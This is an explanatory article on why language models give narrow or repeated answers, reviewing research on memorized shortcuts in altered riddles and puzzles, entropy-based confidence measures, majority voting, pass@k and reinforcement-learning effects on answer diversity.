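Most of these checkpoints have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model measured both before and after SFT has 32 billion. Olmo and Tülu come from the same institute, so the studies mostly test one group's recipes. All of these recipes apply SFT before DPO, and nobody has measured what DPO does to a base model that still has all its variety.

The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their checkpoints, and even some open models are missing intermediate ones. Liu found the largest effect in Qwen3-14B, where all ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions in the base model and 28.5% in the finished model. Qwen hasn't released a checkpoint from between the two, so outsiders can't tell which training stage caused the rise.

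Later training can also make answers more varied again. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight runs for 35 of Parikh's 96 questions. Its successor v3.2, built on the same base model, did so for only 7. DeepSeek trained the model further and changed its reinforcement learning recipe between the two releases, but we can't tell from the published models which change made the answers more varied.

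## Testing whether a familiar answer is a shortcut

We can know which training stage made an answer common without knowing how a model arrives at it on a given run. If a model makes the same recommendation fifty times, anyone who plans to act on it needs to know whether the model is reproducing what usually follows such prompts, favouring one of several acceptable answers, or giving the only right answer.

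A *shortcut* is a process that produces the answer usually paired with a prompt's surface features without using the details that should decide the answer. Surface features include the topic, the phrasing and the form, such as a short story that ends with "How is this possible?". The usual answer is usually right, so shortcuts cause errors only when a decisive detail differs from the usual case, and researchers look for them in those cases.

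### Three explanations and their predictions

| Why the answer repeats | If a decisive detail changes | If the model can reason first | If the user asks for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: it usually follows such prompts | The old answer often stays, though it is now wrong | The old answer becomes rarer, if the model checks it against the details | The model may offer variations on the usual answer |
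| Trained preference: the model weighs several acceptable answers and favours one | The answer changes once the favourite no longer fits | The reasoning mentions other options and returns to the favourite | The model gives good alternatives |
| The answer is right | The answer changes to the new right one | The answer stays the same | The alternatives are worse |

Changing a detail is the most informative of these tests, because a model would be expected to repeat the old answer only if it were retrieving it. Having the model reason is a weaker test, because it can also reason through a solution it remembers. Asking for alternatives is weaker still. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that telling models to think outside the box made their ideas moderately more novel, but the ideas stayed close to familiar solutions. This could be because the models were retrieving those solutions or because there were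 few good alternatives.

The explanations can also overlap. A model probably retrieves the capital of France, and the answer is right.

### Altered riddles

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still talks about a horse called Friday has responded to the form of the riddle and missed the changed day.

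In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly, but 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, they treated the question as a trick when a plain reading was enough.

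The researchers then tested for memorization by giving each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asking it to continue the text word for word.

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
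| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This is good evidence that models retrieve remembered answers, because a general weakness in reasoning wouldn't make them do worse on altered versions of the riddles they remember best. But memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead a model to use the shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles almost word for word as Claude Opus 4.6 did, yet its accuracy fell by only 10 points, while Claude's fell by 63.

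Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, so the 50.7% figure applies to quick answers. The same models might do much better if they could reason first.

People showed the reverse pattern. One hundred adults solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The comparison with models is imperfect because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew but kept the models' answers to memorized ones. The human results therefore show that the riddles are hard for people who haven't heard them, but not how often someone who knows the cowboy riddle by heart would also say that Friday is a horse.

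A model might also treat an altered riddle as a misquotation and answer the original. For example, the expected answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", but someone who asks it probably has a joke in mind. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that looking for a trick is statistically sensible when riddles nearly always contain one. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this riddle does. That describes the error fairly, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from charitable misreading. An easy way to find out would be to tell the models that the wording is exact.

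### Tests of early reasoning models

Two studies from 2025 included models that reason before they answer. The models are now old, but the first study has a control that the riddle experiment lacks.

For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits and called the results "unpuzzles". One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For one colour to remain, the other two counts must reach zero together, so they must differ by a multiple of 3 at the start. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons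 can pair off and all turn maroon.

OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the puzzles and 74.2% of the unpuzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the puzzles and 62.9% of the unpuzzles, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, solved 75.3% and 19.6%.

A model might fail an unpuzzle because it can't solve the easy problem, so Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet.

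| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Same logic, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The difference between the last two columns estimates the harm done by the familiar wording. It ranged from 5 to 19 percentage points across the nine models tested. It was smallest for o3, at about three problems. The rest of the errors need another explanation. For example, o1 still failed 41% of the problems in their new settings.

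The written solutions contain more direct evidence. Of o1's 97 solutions to unpuzzles, 38 included assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. In 22 of these, o1 gave the original solution almost unchanged and got the wrong answer. In another six, the final answer was still right. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the remainder argument from the original and never mentioned that two of the groups were equal. So neither a right answer to an altered problem nor a long chain of reasoning proves that the model avoided retrieval.

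*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. The models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the altered versions o3 solved 59.7% and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 48.3%, a smaller gap. Reasoning probably explains part of both gaps, though the paired models also differ in other ways.

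Some of the altered versions replace one trick with another. In one original puzzle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. In the altered version, the day is hot and rainy, and the dog crosses without wetting its fur because it is bald. A model can fail this version without remembering the original, so the study's error rates combine errors caused by shortcuts with errors caused by ordinary difficulty.

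### Newer models, with and without reasoning

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight pairs of models, each with and without reasoning. The models solved 96% of ordinary probability exercises, but only 59% of exercises chosen because their answers are counterintuitive. They were almost perfect on most of the famous paradoxes. When the researchers disguised the same paradoxes in new stories, performance fell by over 20% on average, and the models without reasoning did worst.

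One item reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

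At the start, the chosen door hides each of the three with probability 1/3. If it hides the valuable sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host can't reveal it. If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. The probability that the chosen door hides the valuable sheep is therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch". This is the error that retrieval predicts, but it comes from a single problem, and the altered version is also harder to work out than the classic one.

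Models make the same kind of error when giving everyday advice. Early in 2026, many people shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests of this kind for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, in which many numbers distract from the fact that the task can't work. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the error in 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These rates don't estimate how often such errors happen in normal use, because the set includes only requests that a strong model had already failed.

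GPT-5.5 pointed out the problem but carried on with the task in 21.7% of the requests. The model identified the decisive detail but didn't base its answer on it, so this isn't a shortcut in the strict sense. When Wu and colleagues removed the framing and asked about the underlying fact, models that had failed in this way often answered correctly.

*AhaPro* (2026) compared the first and last answers in models' reasoning on 400 picture-and-word puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 11.9% of its wrong first answers, Claude Opus 4.8 corrected 6.5%, and the highest rate among eleven models was 22.8%. These puzzles weren't altered versions of familiar ones, so the wrong first answers may not have been shortcuts. The low rates still suggest that letting a model reason doesn't guarantee that it will abandon its first idea.

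### Right answers that are also defaults

A model may recommend driving to the car wash because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it recommends driving whenever the choice is between driving and walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by removing the need for the car. For example, someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

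The study's main test has 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, the object to be moved changes from a couch to a lamp, which reverses the action that human raters prefer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint is absent. The model's selectivity is

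$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always says "drive" has a perfect $p_A$ of 1, but its selectivity is 0.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it acted on an absent one 18% of the time. All ten models made the second error more often than the first. The human figures somewhat overstate people's performance, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. Even so, the stronger models clearly respond to the decisive detail, usually. They did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, with an average $p_A$ of 0.73, compared with at least 0.92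 for the other kinds of question.

Li and colleagues ran the models with their providers' default reasoning settings, so the study doesn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off. They also instructed four models to think step by step, and selectivity changed by at most 0.013.

They also measured the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to "walk" and "drive" when answering without reasoning. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. If the need for the car decided the answer, distance wouldn't matter for the car wash. But the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car wash only shifted it towards driving at every distance. Six of the models preferred walking at short distances and changed to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B,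 chose driving at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. A model can therefore take a decisive detail into account and still give it too little weight, so its reliance on a shortcut is a matter of degree.

Prompts for judge models need the same care. When Li and colleagues gave a judge model the same description of the constraint for both versions of a question, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the version without the constraint. A judge given only the question, the correct answer and the response made no such errors.

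### Which wrong answer the model gives

A wrong answer to an altered problem is evidence of retrieval only if it is the answer to the original problem. *MemoReason* (2026) compared questions about factual documents with questions of the same structure about invented ones. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented documents, but the models rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiarity with the factual documents had helped them in some other way, perhaps by making those documents easier to follow.

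Even an answer that contradicts the altered text can have more than one source. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) changed the example sentences in 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language. An answer that conflicts with the changed examples can't have come from them. The model may have taken a shortcut by repeating a memorized copy of the published solution, or by applying patterns from widely spoken languages, which doesn't require having seen the puzzle.

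### Probability in the first words of a reply

Altered problems reveal shortcuts from the outside. Researchers have also looked for signs of narrowing in the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the *branching factor*, the effective number of next tokens at each step. If $H$ is the entropy of a model's replies to a prompt and $N$ is their length in tokens, the branching factor is

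$$B = e^{H/N}$$

In the Llama models studied, post-training cut the branching factor two- to fivefold over whole replies. The drop could be larger at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 allows about 250,000 equally likely openings, while 1.2 allows about 2.5. The method makes the models look somewhat more certain than they are because it ignores the least likely tokens at each step, so any step on which one token has at least 90% of the probability counts as having a single option.

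Yang and colleagues think post-training mostly steers a model towards opening words, such as "Sure", that lead into predictable text the base model could already write. To test this, they had a base model with 70 billion parameters write replies, with a small post-trained model supplying a word wherever the base model was uncertain. Most of these insertions came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor then fell. This agrees with the metaphor experiment by Fortier and colleagues, in which a cheerful opening made base models settle on one image.

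The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, even in base models and even when the prompt is random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. So part of the concentration comes from the model conditioning on its own earlier words rather than from post-training.

If the answer is in the first few words and those words are nearly certain, the model hasn't compared alternatives in writing, though it could have done so in the computation before the first token. Certainty isn't evidence of error either, since a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France also has a branching factor close to 1. Low branching is therefore consistent with all three explanations of a repeated answer and can't by itself identify a shortcut.

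### Confinement to a small region

In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) describe mode collapse as a kind of trapping. They treat the model's state as a point that moves with each new token. In normal writing the point moves through a region with many dimensions, but in a collapse it stays within a region with few.

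They measure this with the *correlation dimension*. If $C(\varepsilon)$ is the share of pairs of points that lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, the dimension is the exponent $d$ in

$$C(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^d$$

When a text repeats one sentence exactly, the model's state returns to the same few points. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ then barely changes the share of pairs closer than $\varepsilon$, so the dimension $d$ is near zero. In the experiments, which mainly used the base model Qwen3-4B-Base, the dimension dropped as the text began to loop.

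Du and Tanaka-Ishii then weakened the most persistent directions in the model's stored record of earlier tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of 1,000-token continuations that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56%. Weakening random directions helped less, which suggests that the persistent ones contribute to the trapping. But the evidence about internal states is less direct than the description implies, because the researchers calculated the dimension from the model's next-token probabilities. They also used the dimension to decide which texts had collapsed.

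The study's larger limitation for understanding repeated answers is that it examines looping within one long text, and a model can give narrow answers without looping. To find out whether narrowing also involves confinement, researchers would have to compare internal states across separate runs of the same prompt and check whether runs that end in different answers take different paths.

### Why *oak* may not be a shortcut

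A model that says the cowboy's horse is called Friday, although he left on Monday, has failed to use a detail that decides the answer. The prompt "Name a tree" has no such detail, so *oak* can't be a shortcut in the sense used here, however often the model says it, because any tree is acceptable. The altered-puzzle studies show that models use shortcuts on some familiar problems, but not that the same process produces answers to open questions.

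*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models always favour an answer because they remember it. The study removed clues from published logic puzzles that each had one solution, so that many solutions became valid. The models still favoured particular solutions. If they had remembered the published puzzles, they should have favoured the original solution, which was still valid. But when two models agreed on a solution, it was the original only 32% to 37% of the time, while random choice would have given 42%. The results suggest that a model's search order influences which solution it finds first. We don't know whether the models had seen these puzzles in training, so the result may not extend to questions with a well-known answer.

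The One-Word Census offers some evidence in the other direction, because models chose *diamond* much more often for "a precious stone" than for "a gemstone". A settled preference should survive a change of wording, while retrieval depends on which words usually occur together. The two phrases don't mean quite the same thing, though, since people often reserve "precious stone" for diamonds and a few others.

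A better test adds a detail that rules out the model's usual answer. If a model still answers *oak* when asked for a tree with needles, it is using a shortcut. If it answers *pine*, it has used the detail, and *oak* is only its default when nothing in the prompt favours another tree. That would show that the model hadn't ignored the question, but not that it had compared oaks with other trees and found a reason to prefer them.

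The same test works for decisions. Suppose a model recommends supplier A in fifty runs out of fifty, and A's main advantage is fast delivery. The user can change the delivery times so that B is clearly better, then ask again. If the model still recommends A, its first fifty answers were not evidence about delivery. If it switches to B, the user should also make the two suppliers equal and swap their names, because the model may default to whichever comes first.

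## Drawing conclusions from one model's repeated answers

If a model recommends supplier A in all fifty runs, the value of the last forty-nine depends on why the user repeated the question. Some users want to know how certain the answer is. Others want to get a more accurate answer by taking a vote, or to find one good answer among many attempts. Narrowing affects these uses differently.

### Agreement as a measure of certainty

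The simplest method is *self-consistency*. The user runs the model several times on the same question, usually letting it reason first, and takes the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to raise accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that developers now also treat the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence, for example when deciding which questions to pass to a more expensive model.

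Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures its confidence only if the answers vary when it is unsure. Suppose the evidence a model has learned from favours one answer over another by 60 to 40. If its answers follow those odds, it gives the favoured answer ten times in a row about 0.6% of the time. If training has widened the split to 88 to 12, that happens about 28% of the time, although the evidence is no stronger.

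*Semantic entropy* applies the same idea to longer answers, whose wording varies even when their meaning doesn't. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it to detecting factual errors in 2024, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a common version. The user asks the question several times at a temperature above 0 and puts two answers in the same cluster if a classifier judges that each implies the other. The user then calculates the Shannon entropy from each cluster's share of the answers.

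If ten answers fall into clusters of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten have the same meaning, it is 0. A model asked for the capital of France therefore scores 0 whether it answers "Paris" ten times or "Lyon" ten times. *CoE* (2026) explains that Farquhar and colleagues' version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them. A single cluster still scores 0 in that version.

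### When every answer means the same

Liu asked Qwen3-14B each of the 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 40% of the questions when a program grouped them by wording, and for 79% when it grouped them by embeddings.

Liu then tested how well different measures detect wrong answers, using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen wrong answer higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

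The alternative to semantic entropy was *token entropy*, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities within a single answer. It needs only one run.

| AUROC for detecting wrong answers | One cluster (40% of questions) | Several clusters | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.548 |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.599 |

The 0.500 follows from the definition, because every question in that column has an entropy of 0 and so every comparison is a tie. The column contains only unanimous answers, so it can't show whether they are right more often than split ones. The last column includes both, and its 0.548 means that agreement was only slightly informative on this test. Token entropy did a little better, at 0.603, but still ranked about four pairs in ten the wrong way round.

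*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy only weakly distinguished wrong answers from right ones on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.58. Average entropy was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060), so the models were usually consistent in both cases. TruthfulQA is a hard case for measures of consistency because a model may have learned common misconceptions as firmly as facts.

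The single-cluster rate varies widely between models. On the first 200 questions, Liu found a rate of 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. The rate also depends on how the answers are grouped. For the same 200 questions, standard classifiers of the kind used for semantic entropy put only 6% to 9% of Qwen's answer sets into one cluster. With embeddings, the rate ranged from 18% to 95.5%, depending on how similar two answers had to be to be grouped together. The 40% and 79% are therefore results for one model under two grouping rules.

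The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Liu ran them in compressed form. The main runs cut answers off at 40 tokens, which the longer runs showed makes answers more likely to agree. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, judged which answers were right. Its judgments matched TruthfulQA's reference answers in 77% of the cases checked, so some of the low AUROCs may reflect marking errors.

### Larger models and other questions

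Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted repeated errors in Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each general knowledge or science question, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and fifteen at temperature 0.5. If all sixteen answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they called the error *self-consistent*. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The larger models' errors were therefore more likely to be repeated in all sixteen answers.

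In four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy was good at detecting errors that varied between samples, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, its AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, around the 0.5 expected from chance. This was nearly inevitable, because answers that all agree have an entropy of zero, and correct answers can't have a lower one. The probability the model assigned to its own answer doesn't have this limitation, but its AUROCs were still only 0.46 to 0.63.

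Ding tested GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, without reasoning on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The 53 participants, from a university course, each wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers per question. At least 80% of the answers agreed on 77% of the question sets, and in 48% of those the agreed answer was wrong. Since GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong on 52% of all the sets, it must have been wrong on roughly 65% of the sets with less agreement. Answers with high agreement were therefore more likely to be correct, but they were still wrong far too often to accept on agreement alone.

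The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent than GPT-4.1 and slightly more accurate on the same questions. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, it was wrong 36% of the time. Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check of Claude models, using 48 questions with ten answers to each. Highly consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. The course participants hadn't recorded exact model versions, so Ding repeated the GPT comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini version, and the two were equally accurate.

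A model is much less likely to repeat the same wrong answer every time when it knows the subject well. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test five times each. They got about 97% right on the first try and gave the same answer all five times on about 92% to 94% of questions. Many of the remaining errors did not recur in all five answers, although the paper describes them as deterministic. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a vote over its five answers corrected 18 of them. Voting also corrected 14 of about 25 errors for Gemini and 13 of about 30 for Claude.

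Agreement is also a good guide to correctness in mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, each of which can run with or without reasoning using the same weights. The share of eight runs that agreed predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the MATH-500 problem set, and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other tests combined. Wrong answers tend to vary when a calculation can go wrong in many ways, while a misconception tends to produce one particular wrong answer.

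Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the larger Qwen3 on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers matched was 30% without reasoning and 49% with it. This chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two model sizes. It also rose when Althoubi used only problems that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning. The same weights produced both sets of answers, so differences in training can't explain the rise. With reasoning on, agreement between answers was a slightly worse guide to correctness, though still a good one.

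### What a majority vote can correct

Voting across repeated runs works if errors are random and the right answer is the most common one. If a question has two possible answers and each run is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 15 runs is right 79% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 runs about 98%. If each run is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 21% and about 2%. If every run gives the same wrong answer, the vote returns that answer.

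More votes therefore tell the user more about which answer the model gives most often. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates how many runs this takes. If the two leading answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it takes up to about

$$\frac{4}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs to tell them apart with 95% confidence, which is 100 for a split of 60 to 40. After that, extra votes change little. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the limit the *modal ceiling*. With enough runs, accuracy on a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the modal answer is right, however many more runs the user adds.

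The accuracy of a majority vote can rise and then fall as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies this effect, which comes from mixing easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions and has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 45% chance on the other half. If its votes are independent, adding more raises accuracy on the easy half and lowers it on the hard half. Overall accuracy rises from 67.5% with one vote to about 70% with five, then falls toward 50%.

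| Number of votes | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 70% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |

The first few votes correct most of the errors on easy questions. Further votes improve accuracy on those questions very little, while accuracy on hard questions keeps falling. Someone who tests voting with five runs and then uses a hundred could get less accurate answers than a single run gives.

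On difficult tests, voting can lower expected accuracy on most questions. Althoubi's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares single answers with votes over 64 answers on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy on the test may not have fallen, since large gains on the remaining questions can outweigh many small losses. Althoubi also tried two methods of predicting from a few answers which questions would benefit from a vote, but neither could prevent the harm.

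Voting over repeated answers helps the narrower models in the Olmo 3 family less. Karouzos and colleagues took a vote over 16 answers to each school mathematics problem in GSM8K. Accuracy rose by 24 points for the base model and by 0.4 points for the finished Think model. Most of the difference arises because the base model had more room to improve, with a single-answer accuracy of 56% compared with 93% for Think. Even so, the base model gained about 55% of the available improvement, and Think only about 6%. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the accuracy of every model.

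A fairer comparison uses two models that start at the same accuracy. On algebra problems, a model fine-tuned only with reinforcement learning and the Think model with its reasoning turned off both got about 49% of single answers right. Voting raised the first model's accuracy by 15 points and the second's by 7. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the first model's correct solutions, which were twice as varied. But voting counts only final answers, and all correct solutions to a problem reach the same final answer. The gain from voting depends on how often the right answer appears on each problem and how widely the wrong answers scatter. The variety of correct solutions measures these only indirectly.

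Althoubi's results show why the raw gain from voting can mislead. On MATH-500, models without reasoning gained about three times as much from eight votes as models with reasoning, but both groups gained a quarter of the improvement available to them. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike, which weakens voting. It also left fewer problems that depended on the vote, since the share on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

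Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote, using eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56% of cases.

Repeated agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling, which saves money. Ding simulated this with answers already collected, stopping as soon as a consensus formed. This took 20 runs on average instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often.

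### Searching through many attempts

Voting needs the right answer to be the most common one. A search needs it to appear only once, as long as something can recognise it, such as a program's tests or a proof checker. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at problem $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$, then over $N$ problems

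$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@16. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. If another model always solves one fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, sixteen attempts solve the same 20% of them as one attempt. More computing power would help the first model solve more problems, but solving the ones the second model always fails would take a different prompt, a different model or more training.

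Narrowing moves a model towards the second case if it makes each problem's outcome the same on every run. Whether this hurts performance overall depends on how many problems move to certain success and how many to certain failure. On HumanEval's programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think solved 87.7% and Instruct 81.2% with one attempt, but Think solved 95.7% and Instruct 98.2% with sixteen. A developer who can test sixteen programs per problem should therefore prefer Instruct, although its lead is only about four problems.

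Voting and searching can also give opposite results on the same problem. If the right answer appears in 20% of runs and a particular wrong one in 60%, then with enough runs a search will almost certainly find the right answer, but a vote will almost certainly pick the wrong one. A high pass@k is therefore of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

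RLVR raises the success rate of a single attempt, but Yue and colleagues (2025), cited as background by Karouzos and colleagues, found that base models overtake RLVR-trained models when each gets many attempts. They took this as evidence that the training mostly makes a model better at producing solutions its base model could already reach, and that the trained model can no longer reach some of them.

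Which model solves more problems can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance, on each attempt, of solving any of 90% of the problems and no chance on the rest, and training leaves a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the base model solves 18% on average. The base model is ahead from five attempts on, and with sixteen it solves 87%.

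Some later work supports the idea that RLVR can remove solutions. Huang and colleagues, for example, observed a loss of methods. Li and colleagues argue that a model stops exploring after it finds its first successful solution. Liu cites *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), in which RLVR made the tokens more varied but the answers less so. A trained model's reasoning may therefore look different each time but lead to the same answer.

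The Olmo results from 2026 are less favourable to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. With sixteen attempts, the base model and the models trained with reinforcement learning alone all solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K's problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that all the models had the underlying ability and differed in how reliably they solved the problems. But nearly every model was close to the maximum score, and sixteen attempts may be too few for a base model to overtake the trained ones. The result shows that RLVR doesn't always cause a visible loss, but it doesn't rule one out on harder problems.

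A base model's success after many attempts may also be luck. Guessing at random among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses per problem would solve about 63% of the problems. On these benchmarks, researchers need to read the reasoning behind the rare correct answers before counting them as evidence of ability. Programs are harder to get right by chance, provided the test cases are thorough.

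Failure after $k$ attempts doesn't prove that a trained model has lost a solution. A solution with a 0.1% chance per attempt will usually be missing from a hundred attempts but will probably appear in a few thousand. If the base model's pass@k curve rises above the trained model's at some $k$, the base model is still the better choice for a search of that size. To find out whether the trained model has lost the ability, researchers could give it far more attempts at the problems that only the base model solved, or name the method to use in the prompt.

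### Checks before relying on repetition

Rewording a prompt tests whether the answer depends on the exact wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes SAC3, a method that bases its measure on answers to paraphrases of a question as well as to the original. Five paraphrases with ten runs each are more informative than fifty runs of one prompt, because they also show how much the answer varies between prompts.

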